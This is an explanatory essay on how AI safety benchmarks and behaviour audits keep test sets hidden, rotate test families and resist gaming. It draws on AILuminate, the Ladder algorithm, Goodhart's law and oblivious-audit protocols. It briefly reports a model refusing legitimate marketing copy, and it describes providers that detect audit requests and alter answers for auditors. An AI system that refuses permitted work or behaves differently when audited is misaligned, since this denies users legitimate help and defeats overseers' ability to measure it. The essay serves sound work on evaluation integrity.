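MLCommons, a nonprofit association that develops AI benchmarks, uses a hidden set in AILuminate, a safety test for general-purpose chatbots. Version 1.0 covers 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, privacy and self-harm (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILUMINATE*, 2025). Some prompts are open requests for harmful help, and others add a misleading context, such as a claim that the user is an AI safety researcher.

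Developers have 12,000 prompts for practice, and another 12,000 official prompts are used for grading. Each set has 1,000 prompts per category. A tenth of the practice set is public and developers can request the rest, although MLCommons describes all 12,000 as public on its website. The official set is confidential. MLCommons also holds reserve prompts, which it can rotate into the official set and use to check for overfitting. If a model does much better on old official prompts than on new ones, the old ones may have leaked.

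Developers also can't run the official test on demand. MLCommons keeps its evaluator secret too, because a developer with a copy could filter out every response that would lose points. It also discourages techniques that are likely to raise a score without making the system correspondingly safer. For example, a developer may not study the topics in the hazard categories and tune a model to refuse questions about them. Breaking the rules can lead to a permanent ban.

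Enforcement depends partly on developers' own declarations. In a questionnaire attached to the paper, MLCommons reports using a licence that prohibits training on the sample prompts, but not using signed agreements or canary strings. The tenth of the prompts that is public has a Creative Commons licence that allows reuse with attribution, so the ban presumably covers only the rest.

In June 2026, version 1.0 was still the current safety test. The paper leaves out all model scores because the website updates them, so it doesn't compare practice and official results. Such a comparison could detect very small differences. Suppose a model gives harmful responses to 1% of practice prompts and 2% of official ones. With 12,000 independent prompts in each set, chance would shift the one-point difference by only about 0.3 points either way.

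Comparing scores on the practice and official sets could reveal only one kind of overfitting, in which a model memorises the practice prompts and so does worse on the official set. MLCommons drew both sets at random from the same pool, so they contain the same kinds of request. A model trained to recognise false claims of being a researcher would therefore do well on both.

### Small changes can inflate a prompt count

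The AILuminate questionnaire lists 52 ways that a benchmark can go wrong or mislead, with possible remedies. One is "prompt perturbation bulking", which means adding prompts by making small changes to a few original ones, so that the test looks more comprehensive than it is. The remedies include stating how many original prompts and templates the test contains, and using several groups of writers.

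Suppose an auditor writes 100 requests and uses five transformation families to make 20 versions of each, for a total of 2,000 prompts. A model that misinterprets one original request may fail all 20 versions. If half of the variance in results lies between original requests, the design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 19 = 10.5, and the 2,000 prompts carry about as much information as 190 independent ones. The test also covers only five families. An auditor should therefore report the number of original requests and families as well as the number of prompts.

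The easiest way to rotate a test set is to make small changes to its prompts. An auditor could replace all 2,000 prompts by applying the same five methods again, and a program searching for copies of the old prompts would find none in the new set.

### New requests or new families

Rotating items means replacing the requests but keeping the kinds of alteration, which protects against memorised requests. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, cite GSM1k, a set of new school maths problems that closely imitates the public test GSM8K. They report that some models' accuracy was up to 13% lower on the new problems, although Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, put the largest gap at 8%.

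If a model has learned a whole family of perturbations, an auditor can catch this only by switching to a different family. New requests with typos would not expose a model trained on typos, so the auditor has to use another kind of perturbation, such as putting the request in a forwarded email.

Public generators make this difference easy to miss. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) released a program that tests whether a model declines to answer when given defective documents. For example, the program might alter a document to give a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million. The program has 176 strategies for introducing such flaws, grouped into six categories and three levels of severity. At the lowest level, the model should still answer. Several language models write the altered documents, and a document enters the test only if all of them approve it.

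Muhamed and colleagues argue that producing new items for each evaluation keeps the measurement accurate. Let *g_t* be a model's true average score on items from round *t*, and *ĝ_t* the estimate from *m_t* new items. Then the chance that any estimate up to round *T* is wrong by more than ε satisfies:

Pr(max |*ĝ_t* − *g_t*| > ε) ≤ Σ_t 2 exp(−2*m_t*ε²)

With 1,600 items in a single round, the chance of an error above five points is less than one in a thousand. (The bound assumes independent items, whereas the 1,600 items in one of the released tests come from only 100 original questions.)

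The guarantee covers only scores on the generator's own output. A developer could use the same program to make training data, and Muhamed and colleagues describe this kind of refusal as trainable. If training raised a model's score to 95% on the 176 strategies but left it at 70% on other flaws, new items from the program would still give estimates near 95%, which would be accurate for those strategies but not for other flaws.

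A model's safety results can change considerably with the kind of request. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" grades on AILuminate under standard use, while safety fell in every model tested with jailbreaks. A refresh that added only more standard prompts would not have revealed this weakness, though the drop is not evidence of overfitting, because jailbreaks are designed to be harder.

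### How a hidden set wears out

An auditor normally tests a closed model by sending prompts to servers controlled by the developer or a hosting partner, as MLCommons did for some systems. The AILuminate questionnaire lists this exposure of the prompts as a threat to the test. Its possible remedies include keeping prompts off developers' systems and getting the developers' engineers to confirm that nobody will record the prompts.

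Families leak faster than individual prompts. If an audit uses 20 equally common families, someone reading its prompts in random order would see all 20 after about 72 prompts on average, even if the set contains thousands. The reader would still have to distinguish the audit from ordinary traffic, but a burst of unusual prompts about one rule may be easy to spot. A developer that recognises a family can then generate its own examples of it.

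If a model is open, an auditor can avoid this exposure by running the model on its own computers. For closed models, Cruz and Aji recommend fixing the version and the testing period in advance and labelling the results as a lower tier of assurance. They acknowledge that these precautions can't detect a developer who secretly routes requests through another system.

Scores also leak information about the hidden answers, even if nobody sees the prompts. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions. A participant submits 200 lists of random guesses and keeps the roughly 100 that score above 50%. Submitting the most common answer to each question across those lists combines their slight advantages over chance and raises the expected score to about 60%, though the participant's expected score on new questions would still be 50%.

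A developer can't combine language models quite so easily, but it can keep whichever changes to a model raise its hidden-set score. It may then adapt the model to the hidden families without knowing what they are. Limiting the number of scored attempts slows this down, which is why MLCommons doesn't offer evaluation on demand.

### The Ladder algorithm

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed reporting a new score only when it clearly beats a participant's previous best. They designed the method for machine-learning competitions, where people submit predictions repeatedly and see their position on a public leaderboard. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) still lists it as a response to overfitting on leaderboards.

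Let *R_S*(*f_t*) be the error rate of submission *f_t* on the hidden set *S*, and let η be the required margin. The published figure *R_t* starts at infinity. For each submission:

- If *R_S*(*f_t*) < *R*_{t−1} − η, publish *R_S*(*f_t*), rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
- Otherwise, publish the previous figure, *R*_{t−1}, again.

Here is an invented series of submissions with a margin of one percentage point:

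| Submission | Error rate on the hidden set (%) | Must be below (%) | Published figure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.3 | – | 12 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 11 | 12 |
| 3 | 10.6 | 11 | 11 |
| 4 | 10.9 | 10 | 11 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 10 | 10 |

The participant never learns that the second submission was slightly better than the first or that the fourth was slightly worse than the third, so it can't exploit those small differences. The published figure can improve only about 1/η times in total, which limits how much anyone can learn from it. Blum and Hardt use this limit to prove that, with *n* hidden items drawn independently from a population *D*:

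Pr(|min_{i≤t} *R_D*(*f_i*) − *R_t*| > ε + η) ≤ exp(−2ε²*n* + (1/η + 2) log(4*t*/η) + 1)

*R_D*(*f_i*) is the true error rate of submission *i* across that population, so the formula limits the chance that the published figure is far from the lowest true error rate among the submissions to date. This limit holds no matter how the participant chooses each submission.

The guarantee is loose for tests of realistic size. With 12,000 items, a margin of five points and 100 submissions, the published figure is guaranteed only to be within about 14 points of the true value, with 95% confidence. But this bound grows slowly, reaching only about 16 points with 10,000 submissions, whereas the worst possible error on an ordinary leaderboard grows with the square root of the number of submissions.

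The Ladder performed better in practice than its guarantee requires. When Blum and Hardt simulated a deliberate attack, the scoring system used by Kaggle, a competition website, rapidly became less accurate, while the Ladder's estimates showed only a small bias. On real submissions to a Kaggle competition, the two systems produced leaderboards that did not differ significantly. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so using the Ladder had almost no downside but also little benefit.

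The simplest version keeps one record for each participant, so a participant with several accounts can learn more. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An auditor would have to treat affiliated companies as one participant.

The Ladder doesn't solve the problem of learned families, because its guarantee covers only the population from which the hidden items were drawn. If every item uses one of four known families, the published figure can be accurate for those four and uninformative about any other. To extend the guarantee to new families, the auditor would have to count each family as one item, and with *n* = 20 the formula gives no useful limit.

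If a new version of an audited model breaks a rule more often than its predecessor, the Ladder republishes the predecessor's better figure. This is acceptable in a competition, where only the best entry counts, but it misleads people who use the new version. An auditor could use the Ladder for feedback during development and a separate hidden set to grade released models.

### Scheduled refreshes and sealed exams

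EsoLang-Bench contains 80 programming problems, which models must solve in five obscure languages, including Brainfuck and Whitespace. The best models solved every problem in Python but no more than 11.2% in any of the five. Sharma and Chopra expected little contamination because the languages have almost no commercial use. They acknowledge that this protection weakens over time, and the benchmark has a detailed refresh plan.

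The organisers planned the first refresh for 1 November 2026 and another every six months. Each refresh adds at least 40 private problems, written after the refresh date, and may add a new language. The organisers retest every model and add dated results without overwriting old ones. They publish overall accuracy and types of error, but not which private problems a model solved.

Adding new problems rotates items, while adding a new language is closer to rotating a family. The plan makes the new language optional, so a model trained extensively on Brainfuck would still score well after a refresh that adds only new problems.

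The organisers report a combined score for public and private problems, which can hide a gap between the two. A model that solved 48 of the 80 public problems (60%) and 8 of the 40 private ones (20%) would score 47% overall. An outsider could recover the private score by running the model on the public problems and subtracting the number it solved from the combined total, but publishing both scores would be simpler.

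Cruz and Aji propose an LLM Olympiad in which both the tasks and the types of task would change each round. Organisers would collect tasks through an open call and keep the tasks and their types secret. Participants would know only the general rules, such as the input format and time limits. They would submit a fixed version of each model, and the organisers would then run all the models with the same software. Task writers would normally be barred from entering models in the same round.

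The organisers would also publish a hash of the encrypted tasks in advance. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it almost certainly changes if the file does. After the organisers released the tasks and scoring software, anyone could check that they had not altered the exam.

Cruz and Aji propose this but report no trial of it. They acknowledge that a small set of tasks may not represent a model's wider abilities, and that a new task might still resemble something in the training data. A developer could also privately test many versions before submitting one, but it couldn't use scores from the exam itself to choose among them.

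| Design | What changes between rounds | Would it expose training on known families? | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Reserve prompts can replace official ones | Only if the new prompts use new families | Public practice prompts and grades |
| RefusalBench | New items from a public generator | No | Test items and generator |
| EsoLang-Bench | At least 40 private problems, sometimes a new language | Only if the language is new | Public problems and overall results |
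| LLM Olympiad (proposed) | Tasks and types of task | Yes, if the new types differ enough | Everything, after the event |

### Lost comparability and lost scrutiny

Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out the main drawbacks in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*. Refreshing a test takes a lot of work and makes results harder to compare over time, and keeping it private makes independent verification harder.

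Anchor items help with comparison. These are requests that stay the same from one edition to the next, so a difference in results on them can't come from a change in difficulty. But repeated use gives developers more chances to learn them. The auditor therefore also needs a frozen reference, such as an open model that it stores and runs itself. Suppose the compliance rates are:

| Model and edition | Anchor items (%) | Other items (%) |
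|---|---|---|
| Model X, first edition | 80 | 82 |
| Model Y, second edition | 84 | 76 |
| Frozen reference, first edition | 68 | 70 |
| Frozen reference, second edition | 68 | 60 |

The frozen reference lost ten points between editions, so the new items are harder. Model Y scored six points lower than Model X on the non-anchor items, but after correction for difficulty, Y is four points better, the same difference as on the anchors. If the reference had scored 70% both times, difficulty would not explain Y's lower score, and the auditor should suspect that Y's developer had learned the anchors.

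Adding ten points assumes that harder items affect every model equally. Item response theory, a method from exam design, avoids this assumption by estimating each item's difficulty and each model's ability on a common scale. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied it to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. For several benchmarks, about ten well-chosen items were enough to estimate a model's full score. This suggests that an anchor set could be small, although a small set would be easier to memorise.

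For every grade except the top one, AILuminate divides a model's rate of harmful responses by that of a reference system, so harder prompts affect both rates. But MLCommons defines the reference using the best-scoring small open models, which should improve over time. A "Good" grade may therefore require a safer model in a later year.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding bad questions, such as an ambiguous HaikuBot request. If auditors release the requests after their last use, outsiders can check them then, though the public may have a claim to see them sooner.

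Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest publishing test questions in a form that models can answer but not easily learn from. The organisers would release the intermediate numbers a model calculates while reading each question, rather than the text itself. Other developers would have to translate these numbers for their own models. Even if this worked, it would protect only individual items. The proposal includes publishing a representative sample of questions as ordinary text, which could reveal the families they belong to.

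### A two-year schedule for the HaikuBot rule

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model keeps to a developer's format instruction when a user asks for something else, as in the HaikuBot example. The auditor has built 80 held-out families, checked them and matched their difficulty to the listed ones. It puts them in random order and publishes a hash of the list. It then tests the current model every six months:

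| Round | Listed families | Held-out families, first use | Held-out families, second use |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 4 | 20 | – |
| July 2027 | 4 | 16 | 4 from January |
| January 2028 | 4 | 16 | 4 from July |
| July 2028 | 4 | 16 | 4 from January 2028 |

This uses 68 families and leaves 12 to replace any that leak. Each held-out family has 30 requests and each listed family has 50. The auditor writes new requests every time, even for families being used a second time, and varies the format, so that some bots must write limericks or one-sentence replies. The auditor also adds 40 anchor requests from the listed families, which brings each round to 840 requests, and runs two frozen open models on all 840 to correct for changes in difficulty.

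The second-use families show how fast the hidden set is wearing out. Suppose the corrected compliance rates in the first two rounds are:

| Round | Listed (%) | Held-out, first use (%) | Held-out, second use (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 92 | 78 | – |
| July 2027 | 93 | 79 | 93 |

If the four reused families scored 77% in January, their score has since risen by 16 points, while the score on families new to each round has risen by only one. The developer may have learned these families from its server logs. The family gap, calculated from first-use families only, is still 14 points. If the auditor had reused all 20 January families, the gap might have seemed to disappear.

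With only four repeated families, the 15-point difference in improvement has a standard error of about 7 points, assuming a standard deviation of 15 points between families. A difference this uncertain justifies a warning but not an accusation. The auditor could hold the next round earlier, repeat more families, or ask to run the model where the developer can't record the requests. The auditor should also replace a family early if someone publishes a description of it.

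To limit what can be learned from scores, the auditor tests each released version once and rounds the first-use rate to the nearest five points. The standard error of that rate is about four points, so rounding loses little information. When the auditor retires a family, it publishes the family's requests, responses and results. Developers can then train on the family, and outsiders can check it against the original hash.

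Once a family has been used to test one rule, it is no longer new for testing another, because a developer who has trained on forwarded emails, for example, has probably prepared the model for both rules. An auditor with several rules should therefore test them in the same round with the same families. This also spreads the work of producing families across the rules, which matters because the schedule needs 32 new ones a year. Using six new families per round instead of 16 would reduce that work but raise the standard error from about 4 points to 6.7.

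## What developers and auditors gain from gaming, secrecy and disclosure

Hidden families take a lot of work to build and replace. Whether an auditor needs them depends on what a developer gains by preparing for the published test. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways this happens. In each, someone cares about a goal *G* but can observe only a measure *M*, so they act on *M*. For an auditor, *G* is compliance with the rule in ordinary use, and *M* is the score on the listed families.

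### Four ways for a score to lose its meaning

*Regressional* Goodhart needs neither a bad test nor bad faith. The measure is the goal plus some noise, so whoever picks the highest score also picks favourable noise. A developer does this by releasing the best-scoring of many versions. Suppose the versions' true compliance rates are spread around 80% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and chance moves each score by about 1.8 points. If both follow a normal distribution, a version that scores 86% has an expected true rate of

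80 + 6 × 2² / (2² + 1.8²) ≈ 83.3%.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, describes this kind as seemingly the easiest to beat, because anyone who knows the size of the noise can correct for it.

In *extremal* Goodhart, the link between measure and goal holds within the observed range but fails beyond it. When Kang, Sun and colleagues trained image networks against the L∞ attack, moderate training also helped against other attacks, but stronger training raised the L∞ score further while weakening the defences against those other attacks. Such reversals are hard to anticipate because there is no sign of them in the ordinary range.

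*Causal* Goodhart happens when acting on the measure breaks its connection to the goal. Among the larger models that Lunardi and colleagues tested, those that answered consistently across paraphrases also tended to be accurate. But when Sadanandan and Behzadan trained a model for consistency alone, it answered "Yes" to every question about an X-ray. Knowing the answer often makes a model consistent, but training this model to be consistent did not teach it the answers.

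*Adversarial* Goodhart involves a second party with goals of its own. An auditor who certifies any model that scores 90% on four published test families gives developers a reason to train on those four. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. Even an honest developer might train on the four families if it wants the certificate and notices that this is an easy way to get it.

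Optimising a measure too hard may be useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and strong forms of the law. They prove that the outcome depends on how the discrepancy between measure and goal is distributed, and that harm is more likely when very large discrepancies are not very rare. The L∞ networks showed the strong form, while the Patch Gaussian network, which lost nearly all of its gain when the corruptions changed, came closer to the weak form.

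### A model of the developer's effort

A small model shows when preparing for the list pays. Suppose one unit of effort on the listed families adds 4 points to compliance on those families and 1 point elsewhere. One unit of general effort, such as teaching the model the reasons for a rule, adds 2 points everywhere. If a share *q* of the audit score comes from held-out families, a unit of listed effort raises the score by

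4(1 − *q*) + 1*q* = 4 − 3*q*,

while a unit of general effort always raises it by 2. General effort therefore pays better only if *q* is greater than two thirds.

| Share of score from held-out families | Gain from listed effort (points) | Gain from general effort (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 3.25 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 2 |

An audit split evenly between listed and held-out families looks balanced, but it still rewards preparing for the list.

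More generally, let listed effort add *a* points on the list and *b* points elsewhere, and let general effort add *g* points everywhere, with *g* between *b* and *a*. The threshold is then

*q* > (*a* − *g*) / (*a* − *b*).

If better training methods raise *g* from 2 to 3, giving held-out families a third of the score is enough to make general effort worthwhile. If *g* falls to 1.5, the share must be five sixths, and if *g* falls below 1, no weighting is enough. Raising the carry-over *b* from 1 to 1.5 pushes the threshold up to 80%, because listed effort then earns more on the held-out families too, but the developer's choice also matters less to users.

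Gains also shrink as compliance approaches 100%. With *q* at 0.5, listed effort is the better choice only while each unit adds more than 3 points on the list. A developer would start with the list and turn to general effort once the easy gains there ran out, so a near-perfect public score could eventually lead developers to do broader work.

The right value of *q* depends on what users send. If unlisted families make up a share *u* of real requests, a unit of listed effort is worth 4 − 3*u* points to users, the same formula with *u* in place of *q*. Setting *q* equal to *u* would therefore make the developer's best choice the best one for users too. If 90% of real requests fall outside the list, listed effort is worth only 1.3 points to users against 2 for general effort, but an audit with *q* at 0.5 would still favor listed effort. If typos and paraphrases cause most failures in practice,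 training on them may be what users need.

An auditor who doesn't know *u* can set a separate pass mark for held-out families. For example, a model might comply with 80% of listed requests and 70% of held-out ones, while the audit requires an equally weighted average of 85%. The developer could pass with four units of listed effort, which would raise the rates to 96% and 74%, or with five units of general effort, which would raise them to 90% and 80%. If the auditor also required 80% on the held-out families, the developer would need ten units of listed effort but still only five of general effort.

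Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the wider problem in 1991, for employees with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Strong rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the rest, so a fixed wage can work better than a bonus. A teacher paid by test results, for example, may neglect whatever the test leaves out. An audit that scores only listed families gives developers the same incentive to neglect unlisted ones. By Holmström and Milgrom's reasoning, an auditor could publish the test as a diagnostic tool without attaching a certificate to it.

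An auditor can also pay to build held-out families that measure the neglected task. But in Holmström and Milgrom's analysis, a strong reward based on a noisy measure exposes the worker to luck. With six held-out families, the standard error can be about 6 points, so a good developer could easily miss a pass mark by chance. Weighting held-out families heavily is fair only if there are enough of them.

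### When a provider changes its answers for the audit

The developer in this model actually changes its system. A dishonest provider can instead give the auditor different answers from those that users receive. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. According to the report, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches and deleted what it found. This made the library look cleaner and spared Meta the cost of verifying advertisers systematically.

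Most of the theory on such manipulation concerns fairness audits of classifiers, programs that give a yes-or-no answer such as whether to approve a loan. The auditor compares approval rates for two groups and passes the provider if the difference is at most ε. Let *d* be the true difference on the audited cases and *n*_min the size of the smaller group. Changing one answer moves one group's rate by at most 1/*n*_min, so a provider that would otherwise fail must change at least

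(*d* − ε) × *n*_min

answers, rounded up. With 400 cases split evenly between the groups, two changed answers can hide an excess of one percentage point.

A provider can raise a compliance rate just as easily. If HaikuBot complies on 84% of 400 audit requests and needs 90%, the provider has to replace 24 noncompliant responses with compliant ones. A second model that checked and rewrote responses could do this automatically if it could identify the auditor's requests.

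One defence is to plant "canaries", requests whose ordinary answers the auditor already knows, perhaps from using the public service. (These differ from the canary strings that mark test files.) If the provider changes *m* of *n* answers, and each of *k* canaries has a chance *e* of going unrecognised, the chance of catching at least one change is

1 − (1 − *em*/*n*)^*k*.

For two changes among 400 answers, five canaries and *e* = 0.8, that is about 2%. Small manipulations are enough to pass a marginal case and are also the hardest to catch.

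The auditor's position is worse without any outside source of information. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues) proves that an auditor who sees only the provider's audit interface can't detect any manipulation that meets the fairness threshold. The proof assumes that the provider knows the queries and the measure. More queries don't help, because the auditor only learns more precisely how the interface behaves.

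The proposed remedy is for the auditor to compare the provider's interface with a second source that the provider does not control. The two sources need not match perfectly. In an experiment on a public dataset, the matching procedure was right 94.2% of the time, and the auditor detected manipulation with 70% probability using 750 queries, 127 of them cross-checks. On average, matching errors alone would make about 7 of the 127 checks disagree, compared with about 19 if the provider also changed one answer in ten. The auditor must estimate the matching error from independent data, because a provider that supplied the estimate could overstate it to hide its changes.

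For a language model, the second source could be an ordinary customer account. The auditor would send requests from the same families through both routes and compare the compliance rates. Individual responses vary even when the provider is honest, so one mismatch would prove little. The method would fail if the provider recognised the requests by their content and treated them specially on both routes.

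### Why flexible models are harder to pin down

A provider can also answer an audit honestly and replace the model afterwards. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) study this case in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* They assume that the provider must keep every answer it gave during the audit but may change all the others, and that the auditor knows what type of model the provider uses.

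Knowing the type of model can help an auditor a great deal. Suppose the auditor knows that a lender approves everyone above some income and rejects everyone below it, and finds that the lender approves an applicant at $30,000 and rejects one at $20,000. The auditor can then infer the answer for every income outside that range, and a query at $25,000 would halve the range in which the cutoff could lie. But if the model could be any table of incomes and answers, the answer at $30,000 would give no information about the answer at $31,000.

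The theorem shows that if a type of model can fit any pattern of answers, no strategy for choosing queries gives a better guarantee against later changes than random sampling, even if the auditor adapts each query to earlier answers. In experiments on models for tabular data, those with more capacity were harder to audit robustly. The measure of capacity was Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well a type of model can fit random labels.

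These results cover yes-or-no answers, a finite set of inputs and a comparison between two groups. Language models are far more flexible than most tabular models, which suggests that they are at least as hard to audit, but the theorem does not cover free text. Random sampling can still measure what a model does at the time of the audit. The auditor has to test again after release to learn whether the behaviour lasted.

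### Audits that hide which requests count

The 2026 proposal from Godinot and colleagues addresses manipulation during the audit. Their protocol has three steps:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate cases.
2. The provider answers all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, a short code that commits it to those answers.
3. The auditor retrieves the answers to a secret random subset, using a technique called private information retrieval. It sends an encrypted request, and the provider's computer calculates an encrypted reply without learning which answer the auditor wanted.

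One retrieval query to a one-gigabyte database took only about 0.12 seconds, excluding the initial set-up. The provider doesn't have to alter its model, and the auditor learns no more answers than in an ordinary audit.

The provider can no longer correct just the audited cases. If the gap across all the candidates is *d*_C and the smaller group has *N*_min candidates, it can pass with probability 1 − δ by changing

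(*d*_C − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / *n*_min)) × *N*_min

answers. The square root is a safety margin against an unlucky draw. For 400 audited cases among 2,000 candidates, with equal groups and a 95% chance of passing, hiding one percentage point by this formula takes 220 changes instead of 2.

That comparison exaggerates the protection. The formula gives a number of changes that would be enough, but a provider might need far fewer. By changing 10 answers, it could bring the gap across the 2,000 candidates down to the threshold and pass about half the time. Ten in 2,000 is the same share as two in 400, so canaries would be no more likely to expose the provider.

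A similar caution applies to the paper's results on three datasets. With 20 canaries, the calculated chance of detecting manipulation of a criminal-risk classifier rose from 37% to 60% when the audit was hidden. But the provider in that calculation conceals half of its unfairness in the open audit and all of it in the hidden one, so it changes twice the share of answers in the hidden audit. The reported numbers of changes fit this pattern in all seven comparisons. The chance of detection also remained low when one group was small. For a hate-speech dataset, it was only 2.8% even with 50 canaries.

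The protocol would not suit held-out families well, because the provider sees every candidate. Hiding which 20 of 200 families count would protect the audit from selective changes, but the developer would see all 200 and could train on them afterwards. The auditor would have to build ten times as many families as it counts and replace them all after one round. Running the model on encrypted requests would avoid this, but Godinot and colleagues think it requires too much computation for most purposes at present.

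### The dispute over disclosure

If an auditor keeps its test families secret, the public has to trust that they are fair. Publishing them lets people check, but it also makes it easier for developers to prepare for them. Organisations that test models have settled this trade-off in different ways.

OpenAI released its first set of prompts with *Sharing the latest Model Spec* and followed it with Model Spec Evals in 2026. Guo and Wolfe want other researchers to be able to study and criticise the models' behaviour. To check their rubrics, they wrote sample responses, had people label them as compliant or not, and compared the labels with the verdicts. An outsider can repeat this for HaikuBot and challenge the rubric if a reasonable response fails. OpenAI also uses internal tests to measure compliance in image and agent tasks, and it has other, more detailed safety evaluations.

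Anthropic publishes the methods and results of its tests of whether models follow its constitution, but not a comparable set of prompts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes 40 areas in which following the constitution means acting differently from a generic well-behaved model. A second model played the investigator and held about 25 conversations per area, constructing scenarios that forced a choice between the two behaviors. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each conversation on 15 dimensions, from −3 for a clear violation to +3 for complete alignment. Mythos Preview beat the earlier models on eight dimensions and statistically tied with the best of them on the other seven.

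The account of this test groups the areas into seven themes but does not list all 40, include the full conversations, or explain these omissions. Anthropic may have less to withhold than OpenAI, since the investigator improvises instead of using a fixed list of prompts. Anthropic does describe some failures, such as the model refusing to write marketing copy for a legitimate financial product and giving way under persistent questioning about its values. But without the transcripts, outsiders can't judge whether the scorer was right about these cases or missed others. A later card, for Claude Opus 5, again reports high adherence to the constitution, which Anthropic presents as one of that model's particular strengths.

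When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, began testing models, it kept the details of its methodology confidential. It explained in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) that this was to prevent manipulation and that it would publish only a selection of results. Some of its tests concern cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, where the questions may be sensitive. That reason for secrecy hardly applies to harmless tasks such as writing a haiku. AISI has since published an open-source framework for evaluations and, in April 2026, an update on its alignment testing methodology, so it now keeps less of its approach private.

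Secrecy can also prevent a test from being run. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluations of Claude Fable 5 in 2026 because doing so would have exposed its private questions to a data-retention requirement. A public test would not have had this problem.

### What Chan's reporting proposals would change

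Alan Chan, a researcher at the governance institute GovAI, focuses more on evidence that a developer follows its own spec than on test prompts. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* proposes that for every behaviour in a spec, developers either report an evaluation or explain why they have none. Chan points out that the system card for GPT-5.3 Codex discusses destructive actions on data but does not clearly test whether the model pauses for approval when it should. Developers would also report adherence after release, collect serious violations in one place, and describe the processes meant to prevent them, such as making a named employee responsible.

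In the effort model, results from real use are the most valuable of these. A fair sample of real conversations contains requests from unlisted families in the same proportion as real use, so a compliance rate measured on it sets *q* equal to *u* without anyone having to estimate *u*. Developers could report this rate without publishing private conversations or revealing an auditor's families. However, outsiders would have to trust the sampling and the grader, and some violations, such as subtle manipulation of a user, are hard to notice in a transcript.

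Chan concedes that outsiders may be unable to verify the reports, and that the difference between 95% and 98% may mean little even if both scores are accurate. Results from different developers may not be comparable. The most informative details, such as how a developer generates its training data, may be too commercially sensitive to publish. He suggests that a government customer could receive fuller documents than the public.

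He also sees a risk that pressure to report good results would make specs worse. A developer could drop a rule that its models often break, or make it vague. If the HaikuBot rule required a model only to "usually respect" format instructions, three haiku might count as compliance, and the score would improve without any change in the model. Held-out families can't expose this, because they test whatever rule the developer has written. An auditor can keep dated copies of the spec and score each model against both the old and new wording.

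### Compromises

Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, released all 43,090 prompts of an early test but expected later versions to be less open. They feared that developers would optimise for a public set, but also that a hidden set would reduce trust in them and slow the field's learning. Their options included withholding a random portion of the prompts or certain types of prompt, delaying publication by perhaps six months, and retiring a dataset whose integrity was in doubt. The next version, AILuminate, has a confidential official set.

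Of these options, only withholding whole families of tests could expose a model that has learned the published families and little else, because a random portion of the tests would contain the same families as the rest.

For behaviour rules, the best compromise is probably to publish the rules, the scoring rubrics and some worked examples, but keep the current held-out test families private. People can then argue about whether HaikuBot should ever write three haiku, which is the question that most needs public debate, without learning that the next audit will put the request in a forwarded email. They can't check whether the forwarded email was clear, but a second auditor with confidential access could do that before the results come out.

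If an auditor delays releasing a family of tests, others can still check the results later. The delay does harm if a customer or regulator acts on the results in the meantime, or if the developer has withdrawn the model by the time critics find a mistake. But that harm is temporary, whereas an auditor who publishes the family can't make it secret again. This favours waiting, as long as the auditor fixes the release date in advance and can't postpone it when the results are embarrassing.

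A cryptographic commitment makes the delay easier to accept, because outsiders can check the released families, requests and scoring plan against a hash that the auditor published before testing. The auditor needs to add a long random number to the file before hashing it. Otherwise, a developer who knew the file's format and that it named four of 80 candidate families could hash all 1,581,580 combinations and find the match almost at once.

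The hash proves only that the auditor did not change the file. The families may still be unfair, and someone may have leaked them. An auditor could also commit to ten plans, run them all and reveal only the one with the result it wanted. To prevent this, it should register a single plan with a third party and promise to reveal it whatever the outcome. The developer can make a matching commitment by registering a hash of the model's weights before the audit. In a later dispute, an inspector with access to the weights can check that they match the hash and rerun the requests.
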